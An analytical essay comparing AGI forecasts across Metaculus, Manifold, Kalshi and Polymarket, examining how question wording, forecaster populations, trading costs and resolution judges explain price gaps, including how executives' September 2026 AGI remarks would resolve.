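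Changing opinions probably account for some of the eight years. Drew's phrase "next year" suggests that he wrote late in 2025, and over roughly the same months Metaculus's harder question moved from April 2030 to June 2033. If opinion on Manifold moved by the same three years, the wording, the choice of average and the traders would account for the other five or so. This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that both platforms' crowds reacted to the news in the same way, which may well be false. Manifold's traders have often disagreed with Metaculus's forecasters, and a market with few traders reacts slowly.

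The last row of the table is the strangest because the market with fewer requirements has an average year ten years later. That market is Manifold's *AGI When?*, which supplies the large countdown clock on the site's AI page and in which traders had exchanged about 1.1 million mana. It requires only a demanding Turing test. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question requires a demanding Turing test as well as a model car, an exam score and a programming score. A system can't meet all four requirements without passing a test of that kind, so *AGI When?* should have the earlier date.

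Small differences between the two Turing tests are unlikely to explain a ten-year difference in the wrong direction. The market's description refers to a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, whose test may be somewhat stricter. According to the description, Metaculus had a median of July 2028 for an AI passing that test when the market opened. The traders' forecast has since moved 18 years away from that date.

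*AGI When?* also conflicts with the market on AGI by 2030, which stood at 50% on the same day. *AGI When?* closes in 2050, and if that is the latest year it can resolve to, its average of 2046 is only four years below the maximum. Each percentage point of probability on 2030 or earlier lowers the average by at least 0.2 years, so the chance of passing the test by 2030 could be at most 20%. The 2030 market, with ten traders, has a definition that includes expert-level work in five fields, while *AGI When?*, with 1,100 traders, asks for a conversational test. If the definitions make any difference, the 2030 market should have the lower probability.

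### Whether criteria explain the gap between Manifold and Metaculus

In February 2025, Manifold's median for AGI was around April 2028 and Metaculus's for the first general AI system was 4 April 2030. Their different criteria might explain the gap. Metaculus requires a system that can assemble a model car, while Manifold's series requires only intellectual tasks, and software was improving much faster than robots at the time. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, just short of the 90% that Metaculus requires.

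The different criteria can produce a gap of this size. The forecast probability of AGI by the end of 2027 was about 34% on Metaculus and 47% on Manifold. Suppose that any system that met Metaculus's criteria would also count as AGI on Manifold. The two forecasts would then agree if Manifold's bettors thought that, if AGI arrived by the end of 2027 under Manifold's definition, there was a 72% chance that a system would also pass the Metaculus tests by then, because 72% of 47% is about 34%. That leaves a 28% chance that the robot test or one of the others would take longer, which doesn't seem unreasonable.

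The 13-point gap could also arise if the criteria made no difference and Manifold's users were more optimistic. A Metaculus forecast for its harder question without the model car requirement would help most in distinguishing these explanations.

The gap between Metaculus's own two questions, which was 5 years 7 months in November 2025, doesn't show how much the robot requirement adds. The weaker question doesn't require a robot, but it also has a much easier Turing test and no 57-subject exam or programming tasks, so the gap reflects all these differences together. It does make a two-year effect from different criteria plausible.

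Later forecasts make the robot requirement a weaker explanation for the gap. If it were the main reason, Manifold's date should have stayed earlier than Metaculus's. But by late 2025, the Manifold market in Drew's column had a median of 2036, about two and a half years later than Metaculus's median for a system that can build a model car. Whether Manifold seems more or less optimistic than Metaculus depends on which Manifold market we choose.

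### Different questions draw different people

Different questions on the same platform have different forecasters. On 26 October 2026, the number of forecasters on the AGI questions on a single Metaculus page ranged from 14 (for the world's death rate from infectious disease five years after AGI) to about 1,900 (for the first general AI system). On Manifold, the market with the later date and the easier test had almost fifty times as many traders as the one with the harder test.

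This invented example shows how differences in who answers each question could affect the 30-point gap between Metaculus's two questions. Suppose that 1,200 people forecast both, and on average give the weaker milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2030 and the harder one 30%. Another 600 people, mostly excited about chatbots, forecast only the weaker one and give it 80%. Another 700 forecast only the harder one and give it 30%. If all forecasters are weighted equally, the published numbers would be 60% and 30%, as in June. The definition would appear to make a 30-point difference, but among people who answered both questions the difference is 20 points.

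Metaculus could check this by publishing forecasts from only the people who recently answered both questions. That would also remove the distortion from recency weighting, which can make two questions differ just because one got more updates that week.

A third Metaculus question suggests that the site's AGI forecasts are inconsistent with one another. In October 2026, 357 forecasters gave a median estimate of 28.1 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, 3 September 2027, puts superintelligence in early January 2030, ten months before the site's date for the first general AI system. In November 2025, the same calculation put superintelligence two and a half years before the first general AI system.

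The superintelligence median is probably earlier because the 357 people who chose to forecast it expect faster progress than the 1,900 who forecast the harder AGI question. Medians from separate questions needn't be fully consistent, and someone could imagine a superintelligence that can't assemble a model car, but it's hard to believe that many individual forecasters expect machines to surpass humanity before they can pass a two-hour conversation test.

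## The same question on different platforms

When two platforms ask the same question, any gap between their forecasts comes from differences between the platforms. Nobody can score the AGI forecasts yet, so the best evidence on accuracy comes from questions that have already resolved.

### Sixty-four questions copied from Metaculus to Manifold

A program called MetaculusBot copied some of Metaculus's questions to Manifold. A Metaculus employee later compared the two platforms' forecasts on 64 of the copied yes-or-no questions that had resolved, counting only the time when each was open on both platforms.

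The comparison used a Brier score averaged over time. It left out the doubling in the IARPA tournament's formula, so its scores are half what that formula would give for equally accurate forecasts. For example, if a forecast stood at 60% for half of a question's life and 90% for the other half, and the event happened, the score would be the average of 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.085.

Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold had 0.107, where lower is better. Always giving the correct answer a 71% chance would produce Metaculus's score, and always giving it a 67% chance would produce Manifold's. Metaculus scored better on 48 of the 64 questions.

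The employee compared the platforms question by question, so that a hard question counted equally against both. The chance of so large a difference arising by luck was about 1 in 7,500 in a paired t-test and lower in a test based on ranks. The employee also recalculated the average difference for 100,000 random samples of 64 questions, drawn from the set with repeats allowed, and Metaculus came out ahead in every sample.

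These tests assume that the questions are independent, but many were about the war in Ukraine, and a crowd that misjudges the war will get several of them wrong together. If the platforms were equally good, Metaculus would win at least 48 of 64 independent questions about once in 26,000 tries. If the 64 questions carried only as much information as 16 independent ones, the same success rate would be 12 wins out of 16, and Metaculus would do at least that well by luck about 4% of the time. That is still evidence in favour of Metaculus, but much weaker.

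The sample wasn't random either, because the person who ran the bot chose questions by personal preference, mostly ones about Ukraine or from Metaculus's effective altruism category. Every question had started on Metaculus, so the set leaned towards subjects that interest its users. The employee declared the conflict of interest and thought it hadn't affected the analysis, but acknowledged that they would be inclined to think so. They published the code, so anyone can check the arithmetic, and the choice of questions is probably the bigger worry.

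Metaculus also had many more forecasters on these questions. Manifold's prices had more sudden spikes, which one commenter attributed to inexperienced traders who didn't realise how far a single bet would move a thin market. The employee guessed that Metaculus would still have done better if Manifold had had as many forecasters, but the data weren't enough to tell.

For AGI, the gap between the two platforms' forecasts matters, and accuracy scores are a poor measure of it. A difference of 0.023 in the average score could come from forecasts only about 1 point apart on average. The employee's charts showed the two platforms moving in roughly similar ways, though some of that similarity could come from copying.

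### Manifold's copy of the AGI question

Comparing Metaculus's harder AGI question with Manifold's copy of it should be the best test of how the platform affects the forecast. In April 2026 the expected year on Manifold was 2036.4, while the Metaculus median was 2033 in both February and June. Manifold's bettors seemed to expect AGI about three years later.

But the Manifold figure is an average and the Metaculus figure is a median. Suppose the Metaculus crowd put a quarter of its probability around each of 2027, 2031, 2037 and 2060. Its median would be about 2033 or 2034, but its average would be almost 2039, later than Manifold's 2036.4. If the last quarter were around 2045 instead, the Metaculus average would be 2035, slightly earlier than Manifold's.

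So we can't tell which crowd expects AGI sooner, even though the two questions have nearly the same rules. Metaculus could settle this by publishing the average year of its combined forecast, though the answer would still depend on how both sites treat very late dates. A 2% chance of AGI in 2150 adds more than two years to an average but barely changes a median.

If a Manifold market resolved according to Metaculus's own decision, both forecasts would depend on the same judge. But Manifold's closest market is about whether Metaculus's question is too weak, not when the system will arrive, so its 76% has no comparable Metaculus forecast.

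### Equivalent contracts on real-money exchanges

There is much more evidence for exchanges. Gebele and Matthes had to find equivalent contracts among billions of possible pairs. Their software kept only pairs that were on different platforms, shared one of twenty subjects and were open at the same time. It then converted each contract's text into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and kept each contract's 20 closest matches. A language model read the rules of each remaining pair and judged whether both contracts would pay out in exactly the same circumstances.

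A person independently labelled 1,000 of the harder pairs and agreed closely with the software, which had a false-positive rate below 2%. The process produced 1,501 groups of equivalent contracts.

Gebele and Matthes measured the price gap by adding the cost of buying Yes on one exchange to the cost of buying No on the other. Together these pay exactly 1 dollar whatever happens, so they should cost about 1 dollar after allowing for fees and the difference between buying and selling prices. For the most heavily traded contracts, the cost was typically 2–4% away from that. Some pairs of equivalent contracts offered a riskless profit almost the whole time both were open, usually because one platform's price was consistently higher. Other pairs almost never did, because fees used up the difference.

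They also simulated a trader who always bought the pair with the highest guaranteed return and held it until it settled. Starting in 2022, this trader made 15 trades in 800 days and earned a total return of 1,219%, or about 19% per trade. That figure is suspect because a strategy that always picks the largest apparent gap will tend to pick pairs that the software matched wrongly. If two contracts that look equivalent settle differently, the trader can lose on both sides.

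Gebele and Matthes blame the price gaps on the lack of a shared identifier for events. Two shares in the same company are interchangeable wherever someone bought them, but a Yes on Kalshi can't cancel a No on Polymarket, so the trader has to pay for both and wait for the markets to resolve. Their further claim that the gaps do not reflect disagreement about the events seems too strong. Having to tie up money explains why traders don't close a gap, but not why it opened. If Polymarket's users are more confident than Kalshi's that something will happen, Polymarket's price will be consistently higher, which is the pattern Gebele and Matthes found.

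The cost of waiting for a payout matters far more for AGI contracts than for the exchanges' typical contract. If two exchanges had listed identical contracts on AGI before 2030 in June 2026, a trader who earned no interest would have ignored any price gap smaller than about 13 cents if they wanted a return of 4% a year, or about 30 cents if they wanted 10%. AGI prices on two exchanges could therefore differ by 10 points for years without giving anyone a good reason to close the gap.

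### The 2024 presidential election

The 2024 US presidential election is the best-documented case of several exchanges pricing the same event. Gebele and Matthes found that the gap between Polymarket's and Kalshi's prices for a Trump win averaged about 3 cents after costs before election night, and reached 7 cents for sustained periods. Trading on the question totaled $3.3 billion on Polymarket and more than $1 billion on Kalshi.

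In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) compared a wider set of forecasters over the last month of the campaign. Polymarket's average price for Trump was 59.5%, 2.4 points above Kalshi's. The average was 53% on PredictIt, a smaller exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract. Leading poll-based forecasting models gave him 50 or 51%.

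Prices on Polymarket, Kalshi and PredictIt therefore differed by up to about 6 points on a question that would be answered within a month. One trader with several accounts reportedly bet more than $30 million on Trump on Polymarket. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of the 2.4 points this explains, but on an exchange that weights opinions by money, one person can clearly affect the price.

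Their data also offer some evidence about why the platforms differed. Kalshi gave them anonymised records of its election trading. Its traders were 86% male and half were under 30, unlike the electorate. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and whether they backed Trump or Harris was unrelated to how their home area voted. In PredictIt's 2016 market, by contrast, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58%.

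Crane and Strumpf conclude that people trading for profit set the price on a large exchange, while PredictIt's cap on bets prevents this. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the cap, since PredictIt also has higher fees and a more politically engaged audience, and the years differ. Still, the argument is useful for AGI contracts, because a contract with little money in it may behave more like PredictIt even without a cap.

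Their results on small contracts support the same conclusion. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 races for the House of Representatives six days before the election, and these drew $236,000 in total, about $10,000 each. Kalshi's Brier score on them was 0.241, compared with 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight, a poll-based model. In the presidential race, with $168 million traded, Kalshi had beaten that model, scoring 0.185 to its 0.252. Kalshi lost its advantage where little money was at stake, though six days is a short window and the House races weren't independent.

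The scores for the presidential race are weak evidence about which exchange forecasts better. Polymarket scored 0.166 and PredictIt 0.219, but because Trump won, the exchange that had priced him highest was bound to score best. If Harris had won, PredictIt would have scored best and Polymarket worst. Across all 56 state and district contracts in the race, Polymarket and Kalshi scored almost the same, at 0.040 and 0.041.

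Another study seems to give the opposite ranking. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) analyses more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign. It reports that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

These percentages come from different sets of questions, and an exchange that lists only well-known races will look more accurate than one that also lists close or obscure ones. On contests that both PredictIt and Kalshi covered, Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi was more accurate, reversing the overall ranking. Kalshi scored 0.182 to PredictIt's 0.193 in Georgia and Wisconsin, and 0.117 to 0.119 in two Senate races (lower is better).

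The studies found different prices for the same event. Clinton and Huang found that prices of identical contracts diverged across exchanges and that opportunities for riskless profit peaked in the final two weeks. This is surprising if the cost of waiting for the payout was the only obstacle to taking those profits, because the wait was getting shorter. Perhaps new money was arriving faster than traders could move it between exchanges.

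### Kalshi and Polymarket on OpenAI announcing AGI

Kalshi and Polymarket both have a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027. These are the closest to matching real-money questions on AGI, though their rules aren't identical.

Kalshi's rule requires OpenAI to announce that it has "attained AGI", and OpenAI is the source for the outcome. Polymarket's rule, reproduced on its page *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, requires the company or an official representative to announce that it has "created" AGI. Official information from OpenAI is the main source, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. That makes Polymarket's contract a little easier to satisfy, because an executive's interview remark that was widely reported as an announcement might be enough there but not on Kalshi.

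Sites that track contracts disagree about how much this matters. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives Polymarket's rules a C because they name several sources without specifying which one decides the outcome if the sources conflict. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* rates the risk of a disputed outcome as low.

The table shows how the two prices moved. The early Kalshi figures come from Solflare and Octagon AI, which publishes write-ups of Kalshi contracts. Most of the Polymarket figures come from Orrery, ClearMarket and two pages on Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades (*Altman Markets* and *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*). Both prices for 17 June come from other price trackers.

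| Date | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-March 2026 | 16% | |
| 3 April 2026 | 15% | |
| 27 April 2026 | | 16% |
| 18 May 2026 | | 14% |
| 20 May 2026 | | 11 to 13% |
| 3 June 2026 | | 12% |
| 17 June 2026 | 5% | 13% |

In late 2025, The Information reported probabilities between 11% and 15% on both exchanges, so they were at most 4 points apart. The April readings differ by 1 point but were taken more than three weeks apart. The 17 June readings, the only two from the same day, differ by 8 points.

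A price like this should fall as the deadline approaches, even if nobody changes their mind about OpenAI, because there are fewer days left for an announcement. If an announcement is equally likely on any day, a 16% chance on 27 April should become 13% by 17 June, which is what happened to Polymarket's price. By the same calculation, Kalshi's price should have fallen from 15% on 3 April to 11%, but it fell to 5%. Kalshi's traders seem to have become more doubtful about an announcement that year, while Polymarket's didn't.

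If the 5% is right, Kalshi's traders moved about 10 points of probability from 2026 to later years, since the price for an announcement before 2030 hardly changed over the same period. That would be coherent, but the 5% could also be wrong, for instance because a tracker picked up a contract with a different deadline. It's hard to tell from one reading.

### Whether thin trading explains the June gap

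Polymarket's contract is small. By 11 June, according to Struct, it had attracted 504 traders and $78,000 in trades since opening in late October 2025, or about $350 a day. The standing offers to buy and sell came to about $9,100. The 25 most recent entries in the list of trades covered six days and added up to about $280, including one entry for $104.

Yet the price was steady, and the 13% in June was not the accidental result of one small bet. In those six days, sellers of Yes got about 12 cents and buyers paid about 13, before fees. In May, one trader bought about $2,770 of No at 88 cents in roughly a day, a very large order for this contract, and trades afterwards were still at 11 to 13 cents. A few regular traders were apparently willing to take the other side at that price.

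Kalshi's contract also had a narrow spread earlier in the year. For an announcement before 2027, Octagon AI listed Yes at 16 cents and No at 85 cents. Buying No at 85 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 15, so the spread was 1 cent. For an announcement before 2030, Yes cost 48 cents and No cost 57, so the spread was 5 cents. The "48%" there was only the price to buy Yes. The midpoint was 45.5%, close to the 44% that Solflare showed in April. Trackers can therefore differ by 2 or 3 points on the same contract just by displaying different prices.

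That is much less than 8 points, so noise of this kind can't produce the June gap, but thin trading helps explain why the gap could last. Suppose a trader bought Yes on Kalshi at 5 cents and No on Polymarket at 88 cents. With fees, the pair would cost just under 94 cents and pay $1 by the end of the year. That is an annual return of about 12%, which is decent but not large for someone who trades election contracts. The possible profit was also small. Five thousand pairs would have tied up about $4,700 for six months to earn about $310, and buying that many would probably have moved both prices.

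The trade would also have been risky, because both bets would lose if Polymarket accepted a loosely worded remark that Kalshi rejected. A 1% chance of that would cut the expected profit by about 1 cent per pair, or a sixth. Both bets would win if an OpenAI announcement settled Kalshi's contract as Yes and Polymarket's as No.

Part of the gap may come from the wait for a payout. Someone who thinks the chance of an announcement is 5% and wants to earn 10% a year wouldn't bet on No until Yes cost more than about 10 cents. Prices of 5 and 10 cents are therefore compatible with the same belief, so 5 of the 8 points may not reflect any disagreement. The looser rule could explain some of the rest. But the rules and the wait were much the same in April, when the prices nearly agreed, so neither explains why the gap widened.

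### What the AGI prices say about the causes

The table below sets out the real prices for splitting the gap between the two exchanges, all read on 17 June 2026.

| | OpenAI announces before 2027 | OpenAI announces before 2030 | Any company announces before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 5% | 45% | 70% |
| Polymarket | 13% | missing | missing |

Polymarket has no price for the chance that at least one company announces AGI, and its OpenAI contract can't be compared with the 70% because the deadlines differ. We can infer little about the two missing prices except that each would be at least 13%, because an OpenAI announcement before 2027 would count towards both events.

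The known values give a platform effect of 8 points, from 5% to 13%, and a definition effect of 25 points, from 45% to 70%. The definition does not necessarily matter three times as much, because the platform effect was measured near the bottom of the scale, where prices have little room to differ, and the definition effect was measured in the middle.

One way to compare the two platforms is by their odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Polymarket's odds for an announcement before 2027 were about 2.8 times Kalshi's. If the same ratio held for the later deadline, Polymarket would put the OpenAI contract at 70% and the any-company contract at 87%. The platform effect would be 25 percentage points for OpenAI and 17 for any company, and the definition effect would be 25 points on Kalshi and 17 on Polymarket.

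The April prices give a different result. Kalshi's 15% would have been about 14% by 27 April, 2 points below Polymarket's 16%. Kalshi's any-company price was 13 points above its OpenAI price around the same time. The next table shows the split under each assumption, averaged over the order in which platform and definition change.

| Readings | How the platform gap carries over to 2030 | Definition effect | Platform effect |
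|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Same number of points | 13 points | 2 points |
| Spring | Same ratio of odds | 13 points | 4 points |
| June | Same number of points | 25 points | 8 points |
| June | Same ratio of odds | 21 points | 21 points |

In three of the four versions, changing "OpenAI" to "any company" moves the price at least three times as much as changing the exchange, and in the last the two effects are equal. That last version is the least likely, because it relies on a single reading of 5% and assumes the whole 8-point gap is a difference in belief, when the wait for a payout could account for more than half of it. But I wouldn't rule it out, because on contracts with later deadlines, traders demand more compensation and prices can differ more between exchanges.

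None of this shows how much of the 41-point gap between Kalshi and Metaculus comes from the platforms and how much from the questions, because Kalshi and Polymarket both use order books and real money. The gap between two similar platforms is probably smaller than the gap between an exchange and a site where people forecast for points. To measure that second gap, Metaculus would need a question on whether a company will announce AGI before 2030.

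The two most similar questions so far both had a deadline at the end of 2025. In November, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major lab would claim AGI that year. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* shows that Polymarket's contract, which covered only OpenAI, drew $358,000 from about 1,000 traders and last traded at about a tenth of a cent, or a probability of about 0.1%. The Metaculus estimate was about ten times as high, but the difference was less than 1 percentage point.

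## What the September 2026 AGI claims showed about resolution rules

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI. Forecasters on every platform then had to work out whether his statement counted under their question's rules.

### What Brockman and Huang said

At the GPT-6 Astra launch briefing, Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, which cites The Verge. He also said that people looking back in a few years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Fried (2026) reported in the Axios article *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

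When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI. Days earlier, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to the Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

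The contract Brockman mentioned was with Microsoft. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would once have ended if OpenAI reached AGI, but the companies removed this link on 27 April 2026. OpenAI therefore lost a financial reason to declare AGI, which might help explain why Kalshi's price for an announcement before 2027 fell so sharply that spring. However, Polymarket's traders could read the same news and don't seem to have become more doubtful. The change also meant that OpenAI's executives could talk loosely about AGI with fewer consequences.

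On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start and run a successful technology company. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," then added that such a company might soon go out of business, according to Sherwood News.

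### The same words under different rules

The table shows how the written rules seem to apply to the September statements.

| Question | What counts | Brockman's remarks | Huang's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI before 2027 | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI | Arguable | No, he doesn't represent OpenAI |
| Kalshi, OpenAI ladder | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Arguable, but weaker | No, for the same reason |
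| Kalshi, any-company ladder | A company officially and explicitly states that it has achieved AGI | Probably not | No, he credited another company's model |
| Metaculus, both AGI questions | One system passes the listed tests | No | No |

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was surely an official representative when he spoke at its press briefing, so the dispute on Polymarket would be about whether he announced anything. He gave a personal opinion and avoided a formal declaration. Polymarket's rule also allows for a consensus of credible reporting, but there doesn't seem to be one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, presented the remarks as a claim that Astra qualified as AGI, while the Swiss newspaper Blick, in *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, wrote that he dodged the question of an official declaration.

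Kalshi's any-company rule requires a verb such as "achieved" or "reached", and "We're there" contains none of the required verbs. Fried wrote that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had "reached AGI", and Axios is on Kalshi's list of sources for this contract, but the verb was Fried's and a personal belief isn't an official announcement. The OpenAI contract has no list of verbs, so a loose remark is more likely to count there. However, Kalshi names OpenAI as the only source for that contract, and the launch materials contained no claim that OpenAI had reached AGI.

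Huang came closer to triggering the any-company contract in March, because "we've achieved AGI" contains the right verb, but "we" could mean Nvidia, the AI industry or humanity. The contract was still trading in June, so unless it opened after the interview, Kalshi evidently didn't count his answer as an announcement by Nvidia.

Calling a system AGI does not resolve a Metaculus question. A credible statement by OpenAI that Astra had passed all four required tests could resolve the question on weakly general AI, but the results that attracted attention at the launch came from other tests. Criteria based on tests also require judgment. On one of the launch tests, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% when the setup let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% on the standard setup, which deletes that reasoning after each move. If a question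 required 90% on this test, someone would have to decide which setup counted.

Manifold's question writers have set very different standards for what counts as a claim of AGI. *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, which was about an earlier model, counted "statements from key executives" as official communications. Under the same rule for Astra, Brockman's remarks would have had a good chance of counting. For *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, which covered the period to the end of 2025, a hint was enough, and "Welcome to the AGI era" is hard to read as anything less than a hint. In the comments, one user explained that such markets depend on public statements because nobody could settle the bet if a company built AGI and kept quiet.

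### What happened on the platforms

There are no known published prices for the Kalshi or Polymarket contracts in the days around the launch, and no known reports of a formal dispute. Nor is there an available record of how Kalshi settled the rung of its any-company ladder that closed on 1 October 2026. Under Kalshi's rules, it probably settled as "no". A "yes" would also have settled every later rung, and a payout on that scale would probably have been reported.

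The Polymarket contract seems to have stayed open for the first few days. On 7 September, a headline on Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) advertised the odds that "crypto bettors" were giving for an OpenAI announcement before 2027. Polymarket allows two hours for challenges, so if someone had proposed "yes" on the night of the briefing and nobody had objected, betting would have ended by then. Either nobody proposed "yes" that night or somebody objected. According to ClearMarket, only approved users can propose an outcome for this contract, which makes a hasty proposal less likely.

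Metaculus's two AGI questions were still open on 26 October, and their medians were earlier than in July. Astra's launch may have contributed, but too much else happened in AI over those three months to tell from the medians how much.

### How Kalshi and Polymarket settle a disputed event

On Kalshi, two employees independently determine a contract's outcome, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts*. An AI tool called Harrison then checks whether both answers match its own, and difficult cases go to more senior staff. Harrison runs on Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies that could trigger the any-company contract. Claude may therefore help check whether another company has triggered it.

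Kalshi can read its contracts very literally. One contract asked whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call in January 2026. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi settled the contract as "no". A trader who remembered that would not expect Kalshi to count "we're there" as "achieved AGI".

Disputed outcomes on Polymarket can go to UMA, a system in which holders of a crypto token vote. *When prediction markets fail*, published by a16z crypto, an investor in the field, describes a contract with more than $200 million in bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. The contract first resolved "yes" because several news outlets had described his outfit as a suit, but token holders disputed this and the outcome changed to "no".

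The same article describes a very similar problem with a contract on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders disagreed about whether "official information" or a "consensus of credible reporting" should decide the outcome. Polymarket's AGI rule relies on the same two kinds of evidence without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.

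In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket settled the same event differently. Both had contracts on who would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show, with more than $47.3 million traded on Kalshi and more than $10 million on Polymarket, according to Fortune (2026). The rapper Cardi B danced on stage, but it was unclear whether she sang. Kalshi judged the event ambiguous and paid the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket resolved its contract as "yes", and someone disputed that. A final decision was still pending on 11 February, but neither possible ruling could match Kalshi's split payout.

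Anyone who had bought Yes on one exchange and No on the other to lock in a profit was no longer guaranteed a dollar per pair. Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket would pay 26 cents in total if Polymarket's "yes" stood, and $1.26 if it didn't. The opposite pair would pay $1.74 or 74 cents. Traders who saw this will want a larger price gap before they try the same trade with two AGI contracts.

### The judge's share of the price

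Leaving aside the cost of waiting, the price of an announcement contract has two parts:

price = c + g × j

Here c is the chance of a clear announcement, g is the chance of only an ambiguous one, and j is the chance that the judge counts the ambiguous one as "yes".

Suppose traders on both exchanges agreed in June that there was a 4% chance of a clear OpenAI announcement by the end of the year and a 20% chance of only an ambiguous one. If they expected Kalshi to count an ambiguous announcement 5% of the time and Polymarket 45% of the time, the price would be 4 + 1 = 5 cents on Kalshi and 4 + 9 = 13 cents on Polymarket, which were the actual prices on 17 June. These inputs are invented, and others would also fit, but they show that traders could agree about what OpenAI would do and still produce the whole 8-point gap.

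An ambiguous announcement would push these prices much further apart. If traders still saw a 4% chance that a clear one would follow, Polymarket's price would jump to about 47 cents and Kalshi's to about 9 cents. The size of each jump would show how traders expected the judges to rule, so prices from the evening of 3 September would be very useful.

Kalshi's power to pay the last price complicates the formula. If Yes rose from 5 cents to 30 after an ambiguous announcement and Kalshi then paused trading and used this power, a trader who had bought at 5 cents would collect 30, even though nobody had ruled that OpenAI had announced AGI. Yes would then be worth more than the chance of a "yes" ruling suggests, and its value would depend partly on how other traders reacted in the minutes before the pause.

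Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argued in January 2026 that the exchanges had handled their disputed resolutions about as well as possible. That may be right, but when a rule has two reasonable readings, traders still have to guess beforehand which one a fair judge will choose. The problem is probably worse for AGI than for most events, because companies benefit from sounding as if they have achieved it while avoiding a definite claim.

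### Definition effect or platform effect

The judge is part of the definition effect if the question's written criteria name one, and otherwise part of the platform effect. One way to check is to ask whether the judge would stay the same if the question were copied word for word onto another platform.

An exchange that copied the text of Metaculus's weaker AGI question would also adopt its judges, because the question names them. The same applies to a rule that names a source. For example, a16z crypto describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, which depended on a government website. Donald Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website changed on 13 November, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Another exchange using the same rule would have reached the same result.

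Kalshi's staff and Polymarket's token holders would not judge a question copied to another platform. On Manifold, the person who creates a market normally settles it. Two Manifold users could post identical text and judge Brockman's remarks differently, so prices can differ even between markets with the same wording on the same platform.

The 8-point gap between Polymarket and Kalshi in June probably includes both a definition effect and a platform effect, because the exchanges have slightly different rules and different judges. Suppose Kalshi listed Polymarket's exact text, and traders expected Kalshi's staff to count an ambiguous announcement under that looser wording 25% of the time. With the other invented numbers unchanged, Kalshi's price would be 4 + 5 = 9 cents. The move from 5 to 9 would be the definition effect, and the remaining 4 points, from 9 to 13, would be the platform effect.
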